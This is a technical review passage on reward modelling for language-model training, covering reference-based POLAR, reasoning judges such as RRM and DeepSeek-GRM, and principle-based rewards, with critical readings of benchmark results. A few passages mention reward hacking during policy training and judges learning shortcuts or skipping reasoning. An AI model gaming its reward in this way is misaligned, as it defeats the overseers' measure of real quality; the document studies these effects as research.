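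An example from the paper can serve as a training triple. The prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct answer, 3. POLAR-7B scores a reworded correct answer at −1.34 and a wrong answer of 2 at −9.93, a gap of 8.59. If annotators had ranked the reference first, the reworded answer second and the wrong answer third, the loss would be 0.0002, and training on this triple would barely change the model. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 8.59.

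The other scores in this example show how much wording matters. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69. An answer that counts through the letters and correctly gets 3 scores −6.48, which is higher than all the wrong answers but 7.2 points below the copy. At $\beta=1$, the best policy under a KL penalty would increase the ratio of the copy's probability to the worked answer's by a factor of about 1,300, though both are correct.

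### How much of the accuracy comes from the reference?

Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with ranked answers, and on real user queries whose answers they had people rank. The top-ranked answer served as the reference, and the reward model had to rate the second-ranked answer above the third. POLAR-7B scored 81.0% on STEM questions, compared with 54.8% for the best of five published reward models. On creative writing, it scored 85.5%, compared with 57.9% for the best of the five.

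The researchers scored each baseline with and without the reference and reported the better result. The paper gives both results for two baselines, Skywork-Reward-27B and InternLM2-Reward-20B, and both averaged about two points lower with the reference. But these models had never learned to use a reference, and the prompt may have lowered their scores further. It asked the assistant to consult the desired output and then "provide your own unique response", which could lead a reward model to give lower scores to answers that resemble the reference.

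More informative comparisons are in the appendix. One is with a simple similarity score, computed from OpenAI's general-purpose text embeddings. Another is with reward models that Dou and colleagues trained on the same human rankings, with and without references, but without POLAR pre-training. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Scoring method | STEM | Creative writing | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
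| Skywork-Reward-27B, no reference | 54.8 | 56.6 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B, reference in the prompt | 52.4 | 60.5 | 70.6 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 72.9 | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| 7B scalar model, no reference | 54.8 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| 7B model with reference, no pre-training | 77.4 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| POLAR-7B | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

Most of the reported gain disappears when the comparison model can use the reference properly. Embedding similarity, which involves no preference training, recovers 18 of the 26 points on STEM and 20 of the 28 on creative writing. The 7B model without pre-training matches POLAR across all tasks. At 1.8 billion parameters, pre-training adds 1.4 points on average, while using the reference adds 9.3.

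The STEM and creative writing figures are also imprecise. Nearly all of the percentages are consistent with samples of 84 STEM pairs and 76 creative writing pairs, which would give each percentage a standard error of four to six points. That is too small to explain the gap to the baselines, but the 3.6-point difference on STEM between POLAR and the version without pre-training could be due to chance.

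Similarity works surprisingly well for creative writing, where good answers can differ widely. This may be because the answers in the user-query set came from different language models. If strong models write in similar ways, closeness to the best answer partly indicates that a stronger model wrote the answer. This signal is absent when training a policy, because the same model writes all the answers.

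### Does POLAR train better policies?

For policy training, Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million prompts and had GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 write a reference answer for each. They trained four policies by PPO and averaged each policy's scores on 20 benchmarks. With POLAR-7B as the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.36 to 56.33 and Qwen2.5 32B from 64.49 to 70.47. The two policies reached 49.64 and 67.15 with the best baseline, WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model first trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums.

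Here too, the baselines did better without the reference, so the published baseline results come from training without it. Training with POLAR therefore used 1.25 million answers from stronger models that the baseline training did not. To test whether these answers alone explain the gain, the researchers fine-tuned three policies directly on them. Two policies' averages barely changed, and Qwen2.5 32B's rose to 65.82, well below POLAR's 70.47.

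Direct fine-tuning may have been an unusually weak control. It cut Qwen2.5 7B's score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, from 24.3 to 2.8, which suggests that something went wrong with the format or length of the model's answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers alone worked much better and beat DPO with preferences from ArmoRM.

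Dou and colleagues' ablation separates the effect of the reference from that of pre-training. All the reward models in it started from InternLM2.5 and used the same human rankings, and all trained the same policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct. The policy's averages on the 20 benchmarks were:

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Scalar, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
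| With reference, no pre-training | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

In policy training at 7 billion parameters, pre-training added 2.4 points and the reference added 1.0, although pre-training had not improved average accuracy at that size. This result is the best evidence for POLAR. However, pre-training took 175 hours on 912 processors, and no control model received the same amount of extra training on a different task, such as next-token prediction on the same 3.6 trillion tokens.

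The scalar model may also have been at a disadvantage. It trained on "the same preference pairs" as POLAR, which presumably means the second-ranked answer against the third. If so, its training data didn't show that the top-ranked answer was better than both, whereas POLAR had that answer as its reference. A Bradley-Terry model would normally train on all three pairs in a ranking.

The gains are also uneven. For Llama, three benchmarks of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) account for 5.3 points of the 9.0-point gain. Language models judge the answers on these benchmarks and may favour the style of GPT-4o and the other models that wrote the references. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, Llama's score fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

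Dou and colleagues expect larger versions to do better still. They trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss $L$ as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of computing $C$:

$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L=2.4\,C^{-0.0342}.$$

The fits are close, with $R^2$ values of 0.989 and 0.991. They imply that using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 9%, and using ten times as much compute lowers it by 8%. But this loss measures how well the reward model tells policies apart, and it is uncertain how that relates to the quality of the trained policy. Llama's average score was 3.6 points higher when trained with POLAR-7B than with POLAR-1.8B, while the difference was about half a point for the InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 7B policies.

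Later papers have used POLAR without repeating these comparisons. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model from the same laboratory, describes using it to reward creative writing and chat. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, uses POLAR as one of several rewards. Its score rose steadily during training, but a learned reward usually rises whether or not quality improves. No independent replication of the pre-training seems to have appeared by October 2026. Repeating it at the 7-billion-parameter size would take about 160,000 processor-hours.

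### When good answers differ from the reference

Similarity to one reference is a poor guide when a prompt has many good answers. Another of Dou and colleagues' examples asks for a short, witty summary of the novel *Dune*. POLAR gives a copy of the reference a score of 0.47, a different summary that meets every requirement −6.92, and a near-copy with the wrong plot details −7.71. The different summary therefore scores only 0.8 points above the inaccurate one, but 7.4 points below the copy.

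More references should help, because a good answer has more chances to resemble one of them. Dou and colleagues propose this but leave it to future work. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it with BLEU, a much cruder measure from machine translation. BLEU counts how many sequences of one to four words in an answer also occur in a reference, and penalises answers that are too short. On 889 chatbot conversations, BLEU agreed with people's choices a little over 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model, and 74.2% with five. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model agreed with people 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

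The result depended on who wrote the reference. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote the references, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways. As a training reward, BLEU nearly matched a reward model. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Fine-tuning it on the references instead gave 40.0. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, fine-tuning did slightly better than either reward.

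A reward model can also use the reference as a source of facts and requirements without rewarding similarity to it. Shi and colleagues compared the two uses by having eleven language models judge pairs of answers, with GPT-4o's answer as the reference. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, 77.7% when told to pick the answer more similar to it, and 79.1% when told to pick the better answer and use the reference to check facts and completeness. Similarity therefore accounted for most of the gain, but using the reference as an aid was significantly better. An older prompt that included the reference with little guidance on how to use it raised agreement by only 2.3 points, which supports the suspicion that Dou and colleagues' baselines could have made better use of their references.

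Shi and colleagues also used such judgements for training. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen policies on the references, then had each policy judge its own answers and trained it on those judgements with DPO. Policies that judged with the reference scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than those that judged without it. This comparison is fairer than POLAR's because both versions of each policy had already learned from the references.

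References should help most when the right answer is largely fixed. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports significant improvements from adding references for legal questions, and attributes this to the statutes and precedents that determine the answer. For open-ended prompts, developers can instead turn a reference into a list of criteria, which an answer can meet without resembling the reference.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic conversation, trains the policy to beat the reference. The reward is WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer is better. Reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples, compared with about 3,000 when the reward was WorldPM's raw score. If the probability is the usual logistic function of the difference in scores, the reference can't change the ranking of answers to a prompt, because its score is subtracted from each of theirs. The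 delay may then come from the logistic function, which levels off and so gives little extra reward for extreme scores.

### How POLAR differs from adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation learning also rewards a policy for being hard to distinguish from a target. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method that Dou and colleagues cite as a forerunner, a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from an expert's while the policy learns to fool it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to a student language model that learns from a teacher's answers. The discriminator $D$ scores each answer separately and trains with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer as preferred to the student's. The student trains by GRPO with $D$'s score as its reward, and $D$ keeps training on the student's new answers.

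For a given student, this loss is lowest when $D(x,y)$ equals $\log\big(\pi_T(y\mid x)/\pi_S(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. The argument for POLAR starts from the same kind of log ratio. Averaged over the student's own answers, this $D$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$ plus that term, so raising the reward brings the two policies together. In the colour example, a student that answers "red" 80% of the time gets equal scores for both answers and stops changing, whereas POLAR's score would push it to 100%.

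For this to work, the discriminator has to keep training as the student changes, and it is specific to one teacher. POLAR is trained once and then stays fixed, and a developer can give it a new target by changing the references. But if the policy finds answers that a fixed reward model overrates, the model will keep overrating them. Dou and colleagues report benchmark scores for the trained policies, but not how true quality changed during training, which would show when overoptimisation began.

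Research in 2026 has continued to use discriminators that each learn one target. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) generalises the discriminator's loss so that the discriminator can also learn to reject answers from sources other than the current student. The student still learns only from its own fresh answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) replaces the teacher model with 4,000 demonstrations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and trains a separate discriminator for each of two audiences. One policy serves both audiences and takes the intended audience as an input. The method therefore lets the criterion vary, as POLAR does, but only between targets that already have a discriminator.

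## Does a reward model judge better if it reasons in words first?

A scalar reward model scores every answer in one pass through the network, whether the answer is a greeting or a proof. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and responds in words, so it can write out an analysis before giving a verdict. For example, if an answer multiplies two large numbers, the model can redo the multiplication.

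### Three kinds of output

Some generative reward models judge without writing out any reasoning first. In one method, the developer adds a question such as "Is this response good?" after the answer and uses the probability that the next word is "Yes" as the score. In another, the model reads two answers labelled A and B, and the developer compares the probabilities it gives to the two letters. Both methods take a single pass through the model, as a scalar reward model does.

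Other models write a critique and then a score. One example is DeepSeek-GRM, introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes a critique and gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text. Ties are common because there are only ten possible scores. In a variant that Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar, the model writes the critique but a scalar output layer produces the score.

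The third kind of output is a written comparison that ends by naming the better of two answers, as in *Reward Reasoning Model* (RRM, 2025). RRM never produces ties, but like other pairwise models it needs many comparisons to rank several answers. For eight answers, a round robin takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 7 but finds only the winner.

### Training a judge on preference labels

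Preference datasets record which answer won, but not the reasoning that would justify the choice, so developers score the judge's reasoning by the verdict it reaches. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each one receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Training, usually with GRPO, then makes the higher-reward judgements more likely.

Suppose three of four judgements of a pair are right, with a reward of 1 for each right judgement and −1 for the wrong one. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.87, so each right judgement gets a weight of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

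RRM's developers needed no examples of good judging. They started from Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning, and trained them on about 420,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues started from Gemma-2-27B and first fine-tuned it on sampled judgements that agreed with the labels. For some of these judgements, they told the model the best answer beforehand, which sometimes led it to take shortcuts in its reasoning.

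DeepSeek-GRM also writes its own criteria, called principles, for each prompt before the critique. Without them, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. In a pilot experiment, Gemma's accuracy on the Chat Hard part of RewardBench rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when it used its own unfiltered principles, while GPT-4o did no better with its own than without any. Gemma reached 68.0% with filtered principles, but the researchers had kept only those that led to the correct verdict, so the selection gave away information about the labels.

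RRM's developers also trained a control called DirectJudge, from the same base models and on the same data, which gives its verdict without reasoning. These are the RewardBench accuracies in per cent:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
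| RRM 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Written reasoning helped a lot in the Reasoning category (mathematics and code). Results in the other categories were mixed, and written reasoning lowered the score by 4.8 points on Safety at 7B and by 4.0 points on Chat Hard at 32B. The control may have been at a slight disadvantage because its base models had learned to think before answering.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a Bradley-Terry scalar model from Gemma-2-27B on all the data it could use. It averaged 68.6%, against 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM, but the differences on individual benchmarks were larger. DeepSeek-GRM led by 11.1 points on RMB and 4.3 on RewardBench, while the scalar model led by 3.6 points on the human-preference part of PPE and 6.9 on the part that tests correctness.

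The reasoning judge did worse on answers whose correctness can be checked, where RRM had gained the most. The base models may explain the difference. RRM's were already good at mathematics and could often solve the problem themselves, whereas Gemma-2-27B may have written critiques without being able to tell which solution was right.

### Voting over several judgements

A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, but a judge that writes sampled text can reach a different verdict on each attempt, so a developer can run it several times and combine the results. RRM takes a majority vote, while DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores. Adding also makes ties rarer, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can total anything from 32 to 320.

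Taking a majority vote over several judgements of the same pair improves accuracy much less than it would if the judge's errors were independent. With independent errors, a judge that is right 70% of the time would be right 84% of the time by a majority of five. But if a judge misreads a pair in most of its attempts, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. Sixteen votes raised RRM's RewardBench score from 82.2 to 84.8 at 7B and from 91.2 to 91.9 at 32B. When the 32B model picked the best of eight solutions to MATH problems in a knockout tournament, judging each match eight times instead of once raised accuracy from 90.0% to 90.4%.

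DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Liu and colleagues report the increase from one to 32 as a gain of 3.1 points. However, a single judgement scored 69.9% when the model always chose the most probable next word, so using 32 sampled judgements was only about one point more accurate than using that one.

Adding a "meta" reward model raised the result to 72.8%. This second 27-billion-parameter model is trained to predict whether a judgement's verdict is correct, and only the 16 judgements it rates highest are counted in the vote. The best version of DeepSeek-GRM therefore depends on an ordinary scalar reward model. The semi-scalar variant gained only 0.3 points from eight samples, because its scores hardly changed even when its critiques did.

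### Why the usual reward doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts trains it to maximize accuracy, not to estimate how often people prefer an answer. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B. A judge that picks A with probability $q$ matches a random labeller's choice with probability $0.4+0.2q$, so its expected reward is highest when it always picks A, whereas the likelihood of the labels is highest at $q=0.6$. The reward also doesn't depend on the gap between the judge's scores, so scores of 8 and 7 receive the same reward as scores of 10 and 1.

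Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a reasoning judge on the Bradley-Terry likelihood itself. Their judge reads one answer, writes some reasoning $o$, and then gives a probability of "Yes" to the question whether the answer is good. The dataset contains no reasoning, so $o$ is a hidden variable, and the answer's strength is its average probability of "Yes" over all the reasoning the judge might write:

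$$p_w=\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[p(\text{Yes}\mid y_w,o)\big], \qquad P(y_w\succ y_l)=\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_l}.$$

This is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the strengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The log-likelihood, $\log p_w-\log(p_w+p_l)$, is hard to maximise because $p_w$ and $p_l$ are averages. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so replacing the first term with an average of logarithms gives a lower bound that can be maximised instead. The second term has a minus sign, so the same replacement gives an upper bound there, and the combined expression is not guaranteed to bound the log-likelihood in either direction.

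Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead. For the loss $\mathcal{L}=-\log P(y_w\succ y_l)$ it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\frac{p_l}{p_w+p_l}\big(\nabla\log p_w-\nabla\log p_l\big).$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong preference. If the judge gives the preferred answer a strength of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, the fraction is 0.25. If the strengths are reversed, the fraction is 0.75, and the pair has three times the influence on training.

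To estimate $\nabla\log p_w$, the method samples several pieces of reasoning $o_i$ for the answer and weights each by its share of the total probability of "Yes":

$$\nabla\log p_w\approx\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\Big(\nabla\log p(\text{Yes}\mid y_w,o_i)+\nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid y_w)\Big), \qquad p_i=p(\text{Yes}\mid y_w,o_i).$$

If four samples give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, their weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Training makes the reasoning that led to the most confident "Yes" more likely for the preferred answer and less likely for the rejected one. The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of samples grows, but the experiments used only four. They also used the weights as GRPO rewards for the reasoning, so the training run only approximates the formula.

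Feng and colleagues argue that earlier methods wrongly give every pair the same weight. This isn't quite true of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each pair. But that deviation is the same whether the judge gets a pair right 10% or 90% of the time, so GRPO doesn't favour the pairs on which the judge most needs to improve.

They trained judges from four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Averaged over the four models, the accuracies in per cent were:

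| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, scalar | 67.9 | 59.5 | 79.6 |
| GRPO, written comparison | 63.6 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO, critique and score | 57.2 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4 | 61.4 | 84.7 |

The new method beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains in mathematics. The GRPO results are harder to believe. An accuracy of 51% on mathematics usually means that training failed, and the researchers raised any score below 50% to 50%, attributing such scores mainly to formatting errors. RRM succeeded with the same kind of reward, which suggests that the reward can work when the base model already reasons well.

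An ablation with Llama 3.2 3B gives better evidence for the corrected gradient. Removing the fraction in front lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. In another control, the untrained Llama model wrote the reasoning, and a Bradley-Terry scalar model learned to score answers with that reasoning attached. Adding the reasoning improved accuracy by at most one point, so the judge has to learn which reasoning is useful.

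### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

A judge that guesses between two verdicts earns the reward half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with a poor critique by comparing judges' critiques with those people had written for the same pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques failed this comparison, as did 44% of those by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained much like RRM. By contrast, a correct final answer in mathematics almost never came with invalid reasoning.

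The test counts a critique as flawed if it doesn't match the human one closely enough, even if it identifies a real fault that the human critique doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues checked the comparison method against only 49 hand-labelled critiques, and it agreed with 92% of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons.

They then added a bonus for judgements that reach the right verdict and whose main points match the human critique. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus any bonus. Most datasets have no human critiques, so a second model learns from HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus for other pairs, and it keeps learning as the judge changes.

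The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average score across seven benchmarks by 1.9 points, to 63.4%. The paper gives overall accuracies of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points, but the 64.8% doesn't match the average of the seven scores. The method made each training step 26% longer at 7 billion parameters and 17% longer at 32 billion. The judge trained with the bonus also wrote more varied critiques, using 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone.

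### Does reasoning benefit more from a larger model?

Wang and colleagues also compared published scalar and generative models on these seven benchmarks, which were recent enough to make leaks into the training data less likely. The scalar row in this table shows the best of three 8-billion-parameter models and a single 70-billion-parameter one. The untrained row is the Qwen model from which the other three generative judges started. I.e., it is a judge that has had no reward training. Average accuracies are in per cent:

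| Judge | 7–8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |
| Generative, untrained | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 | – |
| With critique bonus | 63.4 | 73.0 | – |

They conclude that scalar models are better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative models gain more from size. The results fit this, but the untrained model improved by 14.6 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, more than any of the trained judges. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from a weak 7-billion-parameter starting model. The two sizes of scalar model also came from different developers and were trained on different data.

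RRM's control experiment better separates the effects of size and reasoning. DirectJudge, which doesn't reason before judging, gained 10.2 points on RewardBench between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while RRM, which does, gained 9.0. Nikulkov's scalar models also improved greatly with size on RewardBench 2. The advantage of larger generative judges therefore need not come from reasoning.

### Reasoning compared with better data

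*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for reasoning. Its Branch-and-Rethink judge works in two turns. In the first, it picks a few criteria from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and picks the better one. On RM-Bench, it used an average of 2.5 criteria per pair of answers.

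Jiao and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, penalizing it for wrong verdicts and much more heavily for skipping the required format. Without the format penalty, it learned to give verdicts with no reasoning. Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on RMB by 3.7 points, and keeping a second turn but removing the choice of criteria lowered it by up to 2.8. Third and fourth turns made the judge worse, perhaps because it began to find faults that weren't there.

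Branch-and-Rethink, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 84.2% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, averaged 78.8%. It scored higher than Branch-and-Rethink on RewardBench and fell behind mainly on RM-Bench. Branch-and-Rethink took 15.9 seconds per pair on two H100 processors, about 64 times the scalar model's 0.25 seconds. The two models also have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

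A newer scalar model closes most of that gap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, report an average of 83.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers trained on what Wu and colleagues describe as 20 million human-enhanced annotations. That average covers RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so it isn't comparable with Branch-and-Rethink's 84.2%. But the two sets of benchmarks overlap, and both 8-billion-parameter models below started from Qwen3-8B:

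| Model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 8B | Two-turn comparison | 91.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| Branch-and-Rethink 14B | Two-turn comparison | 92.1 | 85.9 | 89.0 |

A scalar model and a reasoning judge of the same size, built on the same base model, have similar benchmark accuracy. Branch-and-Rethink 8B, a reasoning judge, needs 9.5 seconds per pair, whereas Jiao and colleagues timed an older 7-billion-parameter scalar model at 0.015 seconds. A developer with enough good preference data can apparently get similar accuracy from a scalar model in a tiny fraction of the time.

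Reasoning may still be the better option when data is scarce. Wu and colleagues trained their own judge from Qwen3-8B on only 20,000 examples. With reasoning, it averaged 84.2% on the three benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2. But Qwen3-8B could already reason, so the judge's reasoning ability depended on more data than those 20,000 examples.

### Combining scores and reasoning

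A judge's speed matters most when it has to compare many answers. At 9.5 seconds each, the 28 comparisons in a round robin among eight answers would take more than four minutes if run one after another. IRPM (2026) learns from pairwise labels to score each answer separately, so eight answers need only eight judgements.

LatentRM (2026) combines the two approaches differently, by letting the model reason and then producing the score with a scalar output. The evidence for this design so far comes from single training runs. Matched tests of similar designs have found little benefit. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the semi-scalar model averaged 68.7% and the plain scalar model 68.6%, and Feng and colleagues' scalar model gained little from reasoning written by another model.

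Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow judge writes out its reasoning only when its quick verdict is uncertain. Given both answers, the model first assigns a probability to each of the verdicts A and B as its next token. The program then checks two measures. One is the difference between the two probabilities, and the other is low when the model gives noticeable probability to tokens that are not verdicts. If both measures fall below their thresholds, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to treat as a signal to write out its reasoning. Otherwise, the program keeps the quick verdict.

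The same network does both jobs. It first learns quick verdicts from labelled pairs and then learns to reason through GRPO. With 8 billion parameters, it produced these accuracies in per cent:

| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
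| Tokens saved by the mixed mode | 39.1 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 22.5 |

The 6.6-point gap between quick and reasoned verdicts is much larger than the gap between DirectJudge and RRM, but it probably overstates the value of reasoning because the reasoning mode had an extra stage of training. The quick mode's loss is also odd because, as printed, it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between two probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, so even a perfect verdict leaves a loss of 0.313.

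The mixed mode performed as well as reasoning every time but still generated more than three quarters as many tokens. It saved the most tokens on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, and very few on the difficult questions in JudgeBench. The saving may be closer to the JudgeBench figure when the judge compares answers from a single policy, because these are often close in quality.

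## Does it help to score answers against written criteria?

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles before it judges, but its training still rewards it for naming the answer that people preferred. In other methods, the reward model instead predicts whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as "the code has comments", and it can do this for one answer at a time. A list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt is called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric analytic if it asks for a score on each of several dimensions, and atomic if every item is a yes-or-no question. Regression on fixed attributes, such as the five in HelpSteer2, is analytic and uses the same dimensions for every prompt. Most rubrics used as rewards are atomic and written for one prompt.

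### Turning written feedback into criteria

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, takes its criteria from feedback that people had already written. Its dataset has 40,821 prompts with two answers each, and up to three annotators wrote a paragraph about every answer. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles each paragraph touched on and gave each principle a verdict of yes, no or partially, with a supporting quotation. For instance, a complaint that a program lacked comments became "includes inline comments: no".

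The researchers then dropped principles whose quotation did not match the feedback, all the "partially" verdicts, and "helpfulness", which is an overall judgement rather than a particular quality. They kept each remaining principle only if every other annotator of that answer had named a similar one. These filters cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that different annotators shared. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and their majority view matched the extracted verdict 88.9% of the time. The agreement rule probably favours common principles, such as clarity and accuracy, over an unusual fault that only one careful annotator noticed.

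Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a principle $c$. The reward is

$$r(x,y,c)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c)-\log p(\text{No}\mid x,y,c).$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. The reward falls to 0.41 if "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, and to −1.39 if "Yes" has 0.2 and "No" 0.8. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a fixed zero point, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely.

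Wang and colleagues compared the model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on people's preferences between the same answers. They also built PrincipleBench, a test of 487 pairs in which one answer meets a given principle and the other does not. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Trained on "helpfulness" only | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
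| Trained on all principles, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Trained on all principles, asked about the one that fits the test category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same, with written reasoning (32B) | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The criterion model beats Bradley-Terry by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench, but its input, unlike the Bradley-Terry model's, includes which quality the test is about. When the criterion was always accuracy, the lead fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench, where sampling error is about two points. So most of the JudgeBench gain comes from having the right criterion at test time. This is a legitimate way to use the method, but in ordinary chat someone has to choose the criterion.

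On RM-Bench, the criterion model gains most on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It scored 80.5 on these and Bradley-Terry scored 64.2, while Bradley-Terry was ahead on the easy pairs (89.2 to 85.5). Asking about one quality seems to make the score less sensitive to presentation. More surprisingly, the Bradley-Terry model picked the right answer on PrincipleBench 89.5% of the time without being given the principle, presumably because an answer that is clearer or more complete is usually better overall too.

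To train the policy, Wang and colleagues attached one principle to each prompt but did not show it to the policy. GRPO training with the reasoning version of the reward model raised Qwen3-32B from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena-Hard v2 and from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench. With the Bradley-Terry model, it reached 47.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and 67.4 on WildBench. The Arena-Hard gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the reasoning version also writes out its reasoning before each verdict, using about a hundred times as much compute.

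### A rubric for every prompt

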